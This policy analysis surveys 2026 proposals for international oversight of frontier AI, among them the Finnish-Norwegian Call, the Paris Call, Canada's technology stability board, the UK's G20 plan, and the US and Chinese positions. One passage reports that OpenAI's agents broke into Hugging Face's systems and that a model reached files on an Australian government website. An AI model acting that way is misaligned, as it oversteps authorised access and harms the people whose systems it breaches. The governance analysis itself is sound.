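It is not publicly known whether a third edition has funding. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and named Bengio as chair for 2025 only. Talks at the UN and among the national institutes were meant to help find that home. The promise has no end date, so it could cover a third edition, but no amount was specified.

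Every candidate for a new host has drawbacks. In 2024, Carnegie considered the group of institutes that became the Network the logical successor, but worried about its institutional uncertainties. The Network still has no known budget or secretariat. The OECD has done similar work well but has a fairly exclusive membership. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, is less politically contentious but has weaker funding.

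Bengio pledged at the New Delhi summit to continue supporting such reports, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). If the series stays annual, the next edition would appear in early 2027, a few months before the Geneva summit. Mila expects the UN panel's next annual report to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

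## Who wants a stronger international body, and who opposes it?

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI. Canada wants a board modelled on the one that coordinates financial regulators, and the UK wants to develop standards through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. The United States rejects global controls on AI, and China did not sign the September text. As of early December 2026, no new institution had been created.

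### Why the question returned in 2026

Governments returned to the idea of an international body in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and one of its models reached files on an Australian government website. Financial regulators were among the first to ask for a global response. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across borders. On 31 August he wrote to the G20's finance ministers that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Seers, 2026, *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*). He wanted priority given to supporting safe release "on a global basis".

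The UN's forum for such questions, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva in July. The General Assembly created it alongside the UN scientific panel. Governments can exchange views there, but they can't adopt binding rules.

The Security Council can bind all UN members, and on 23 September it held a meeting on AI at France's initiative. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both used it to call for a global organisation that would set AI standards, according to a Wall Street Journal account on the Greek site Reporter.gr. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported Amodei's three proposals:

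- narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons;
- evaluation and verification systems that let states see what frontier models can do and check each other's compliance;
- common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, with a system for reporting serious incidents.

The first proposal is the easiest to agree on and would probably change the least, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits states from developing biological weapons by any method. The convention has no way to check compliance. Amodei's second proposal is to create one for AI, which is much harder. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so both would have to accept it.

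A former chief of staff at the OECD criticised the session in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Apart from member states' representatives, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, and nobody spoke for civil society. Many Council members also said the Council's work should not encroach on other UN agencies. She thought the Council should have discussed the proposal that Finland and Norway had launched two days earlier.

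### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb quickly wrote the proposal for an international body to oversee AI development. Støre said that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to join within ten minutes of hearing from him. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre was responding to concerns that people at AI companies had expressed about their own systems.

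The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders made three demands:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
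- **UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" is oddly placed, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to legislate. The demand on UN members is also weaker than it appears, because a government can explore an institution without supporting one. Støre described something considerably more ambitious than the text he signed when he compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

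Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the leaders did not specify capability thresholds. Ministers had planned to work on risk thresholds after the 2024 Seoul summit, but that plan lapsed. Without agreed thresholds, the institution would not know when to convene governments.

The Finnish president's list of 21 September has 22 names: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Press counts differ slightly; a day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The list remained open, so it may have grown since.

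Ten of the 20 countries had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other ten are Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and South Africa. The Call brought in new supporters, but most of the Bletchley countries with large AI industries did not join. Besides the United States and China, those absent included the UK, France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

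France and the UK had still not signed by 24 September. ChannelNews suggested they might have preferred to lead their own initiative, which fits what both did next. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the Call and repeated its demand on UN members, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

### The Paris Call of November

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft,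 Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, probably because some signatories joined late.

The Paris Call supports an international institution less strongly than the leaders did in September. They wanted UN members to explore an institution with three defined tasks. In November the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", and only for reporting incidents. For testing methods, they pointed to the existing Network of national institutes. The September leaders also wanted independent evaluation to be mandatory, but under the Paris Call developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

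In other respects the Paris text is more concrete. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. If the signatories keep these promises, outsiders will be able to compare test results much more easily.

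Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement contained no timetable and no penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was weak, and it sets no common limits on risk. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

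### Carney's technology stability board

In mid-September, Carney suggested a body for AI similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, calls it a "technology stability board". It would help set rules and limits for AI, but neither man has published a detailed plan.

The G20 founded the FSB in 2009, during the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, along with several international organisations. It decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal duties. It gets results in four steps:

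1. The members identify a weakness in the financial system.
2. They agree on a standard, or a specialised committee writes one.
3. National authorities put the standard into their own rules.
4. The members review each other's progress and publish the results.

Every year the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes a list of the very large banks whose failure could endanger the world economy. It cannot order these banks to do anything, but national regulators require them to hold extra capital. The FSB has influence because its members already have power at home, and because a country that ignores an agreed standard has to explain itself to the other members.

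A board could start without a treaty and agree on which AI models need testing before release and what the tests should cover. Members could also review each other, which no summit has arranged for the Bletchley promises. The Network has already produced some common testing methods that a board could adopt.

The third step is the difficult one. Banking regulators can inspect a bank, fine it or close it, but most national AI institutes cannot even demand to see a model, so a board that coordinated them would have few powers to coordinate. Governments would first have to pass laws creating such powers, as the EU has done.

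Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with their purpose, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The FSB, by contrast, leaves the inspection of individual banks to national regulators. A board that examined models itself would need its own testers, secure computers and access to unreleased systems, which would make it much more like the IAEA, the body Støre used as a comparison.

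Solomon has tried to build support among other ministers. On 18 September he convened a meeting on AI safety with G20 counterparts, and on 22 September he discussed the board with the G7. The UK–Canada renewal in October refers to a meeting of "like-minded" ministers that he convened. If this was the 18 September meeting, some G20 members were probably absent.

Canada seems unsure how far it wants to lead. When asked on 23 September whether Canada was taking a leading role in these efforts, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules on chatbots, and to Canada's investment in Bengio's research (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). By 3 December, after the cyber attack on Canada's export control system, he was more insistent, calling the need for a global safety board urgent, according to Global News.

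### The British plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, did not join the September Call at its launch, saying he preferred to develop AI safety standards through the G20. Downing Street confirmed in November that he wanted AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and he has asked UK AISI to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting. Bailey backed the plan later that month and called for more international testing, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

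One advantage of the G20 over the Finnish and Norwegian initiative is that the United States and China both belong to it. It also created the FSB, so it could create a similar board for AI if its members wanted one. But the G20 works by consensus, so if the UK put AI on the agenda and drafted a text, Washington or Beijing could refuse it or reduce it to generalities.

The British government has tried to present itself as an honest broker between the two. In September King Charles received Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the head of China's expert committee on AI governance. He asked them to seek a common position, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, another Wall Street Journal account. Few governments could have brought these people together, but none of the guests can commit the United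 States or China to anything.

The UK and the countries behind the Call may also be moving closer together. According to the Cabinet Office, the British and Norwegian ministers agreed in their joint statement of 12 November to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums. This could eventually connect Støre's proposed institution with Burnham's standards, but the ministers named neither.

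### The American refusal

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He has also attributed the growing calls for regulation to a conspiracy.

Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, gave a more reasoned version at the UN the next day. He agreed that AI is advancing quickly, but did not accept this as a reason to stop its development or restrict it through new global governance structures. The administration sees AI as a race with China, in which a common rule can hurt the leader most. It also prefers to let companies supervise themselves, as they promised to do in the White House accord a week later.

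Kratsios's objection fits some of the proposals better than others. The September Call did not propose a pause or slowdown. Testing before release could delay a launch, but the US government has itself delayed models in 2026 to examine them and blocked foreigners from using some of them. Washington evidently accepts government control of frontier AI in some cases, and its real objection is to sharing that control with other countries.

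American companies are divided. Altman and Amodei want a global standards body. In July, Hassabis proposed starting with an American one, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body's work could become the basis for international standards. The idea won some support within the administration but stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang and Elon Musk told Trump they opposed it.

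Opposition in Washington is partly ideological, but it also comes from industry. Some of the largest AI companies argued successfully against a voluntary body under American control, and would presumably fight harder against a mandatory one under the UN.

### China's position and the talks with Washington

China has been more open to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, supported discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

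These proposals differ from the September Call in emphasis. China has stressed equal access to AI and help for developing countries, whereas the Call begins with the dangers of frontier models, although it also aims to avoid a wider gap in access. China is understandably suspicious of American companies' calls for a common slowdown, which would preserve the American lead. China's absence from the Call is therefore weak evidence that it opposes a global body in principle. It may object mainly to joining one that Western governments designed.

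Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI at the White House on 24 September. The next day the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters.

An incident channel would be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country attacked a power company in the other, whose government then had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The channel does not require either side to test a model or reveal what its models can do. Other countries are not included in these talks, although an accident could affect them just as badly.

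The table compares the main proposals for international cooperation.

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do | Position of the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| International institution, September Call | 20 countries and the European Commission | Set standards, enable verification, convene states at capability thresholds | Neither had signed at the launch |
| Technology stability board | Canada | Help to set rules; in Solomon's version, also evaluate models | The US opposes new global structures; China's view is unclear |
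| G20 standards | UK | Develop international standards for AI safety | Both are G20 members and could block a text |
| Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies | Common evaluation framework, shared findings, incident reports | Neither signed, but the US took part in the meeting |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Promote cooperation on AI and wider access to it | China's own proposal |
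| US–China dialogue | United States and China | Discuss AI and communicate about incidents | Both take part |

### Could a body without the US and China verify anything?

A new body could verify some things. Anyone can test a model that is on sale or free to download, including the many Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. The European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September Call, can also use its powers under the AI Act. The new body could pool such results and share them with countries that have no testers of their own, which is part of what the leaders asked for.

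To check that a developer has properly tested a model it has not released, inspectors have to know that the model exists, see the tests or run their own, and confirm that the company later releases the same version. Inspectors outside the two leading countries would need the company's consent at each stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft may well consent, since they signed the Paris Call, but the White House could ask them to refuse, as it reportedly did over British testers in September. A body without American participation would be least able to inspect internal training and tests, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

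Nuclear inspection is an imperfect precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the IAEA, and its inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material. Model weights are easier to copy and hide, and inspecting them could expose a company's most valuable secrets. The Wall Street Journal account noted that many analysts doubt a standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese support. They are largely right about verification, but a smaller group could still develop standards and report incidents, and the two powers could join later.

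### Would a treaty be too slow?

Matthias Spielkamp, who leads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and that the EU and the United States could use existing European law and laws against hacking, with billions in fines or prison sentences for executives.

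His view has some historical support. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect about three and a half years later, in July 1957. OpenAI released GPT-4 about three and a half years before the September Call, so negotiators who started then would have written rules for systems that could do far less than those of 2026.

The former OECD official argues that governments can move much faster in a crisis if they first decide what a new body has to do. She cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Unlike the task force, the energy agency rests on a treaty. Its founders signed the agreement in November 1974, 13 months after the oil embargo began, and applied it provisionally while their parliaments ratified it. But they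 were a small group of allies that all needed oil, so they had fewer differences to settle than the UN's members have over AI.

Avoiding a treaty does not guarantee speed either. Some FSB members took well over a decade to apply all the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Governments can also easily abandon an informal agreement. The official cites the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax as another example of fast cooperation, but she also writes that it unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States.

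The objection about speed is therefore a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but a weaker reason not to start negotiating one. Spielkamp's alternative is compatible with an international body, and European regulators could act on it now. It would do less for Kenya or Moldova, which signed the Call and cannot expect an American company to fear their courts.

### Do states without leading developers have leverage?

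The countries pushing for global rules mostly use frontier AI rather than produce it, but they have some things that the producers need. The EU is a large market with enforceable rules. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September Call and the Paris Call. The UK has testers whose findings American companies have used to fix their models.

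Using this leverage is risky. If the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making machines to force the United States to negotiate, it would damage its largest technology company and invite retaliation. The United States suspended its technology deal with the UK in 2025 over a trade dispute. Canada was also in a poor position to bargain because it had pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August 2026.

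Market access is safer to use as leverage, but it works only on companies that want to sell in foreign markets, and Anthropic did not at first offer Mythos 5.1 abroad. The companies most worried about regulation can also lobby their own governments, as Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk did against Hassabis's proposal.

Persuasion has achieved more so far. Within seven weeks of the September Call, governments with little power over American companies had persuaded three of them (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) to sign a promise to build shutdown mechanisms and disclose known risks. The US government did not sign. The companies had reason to agree, since common rules would also bind their competitors. Access to the newest models has been harder to obtain, and Bailey was still asking for it in late November.
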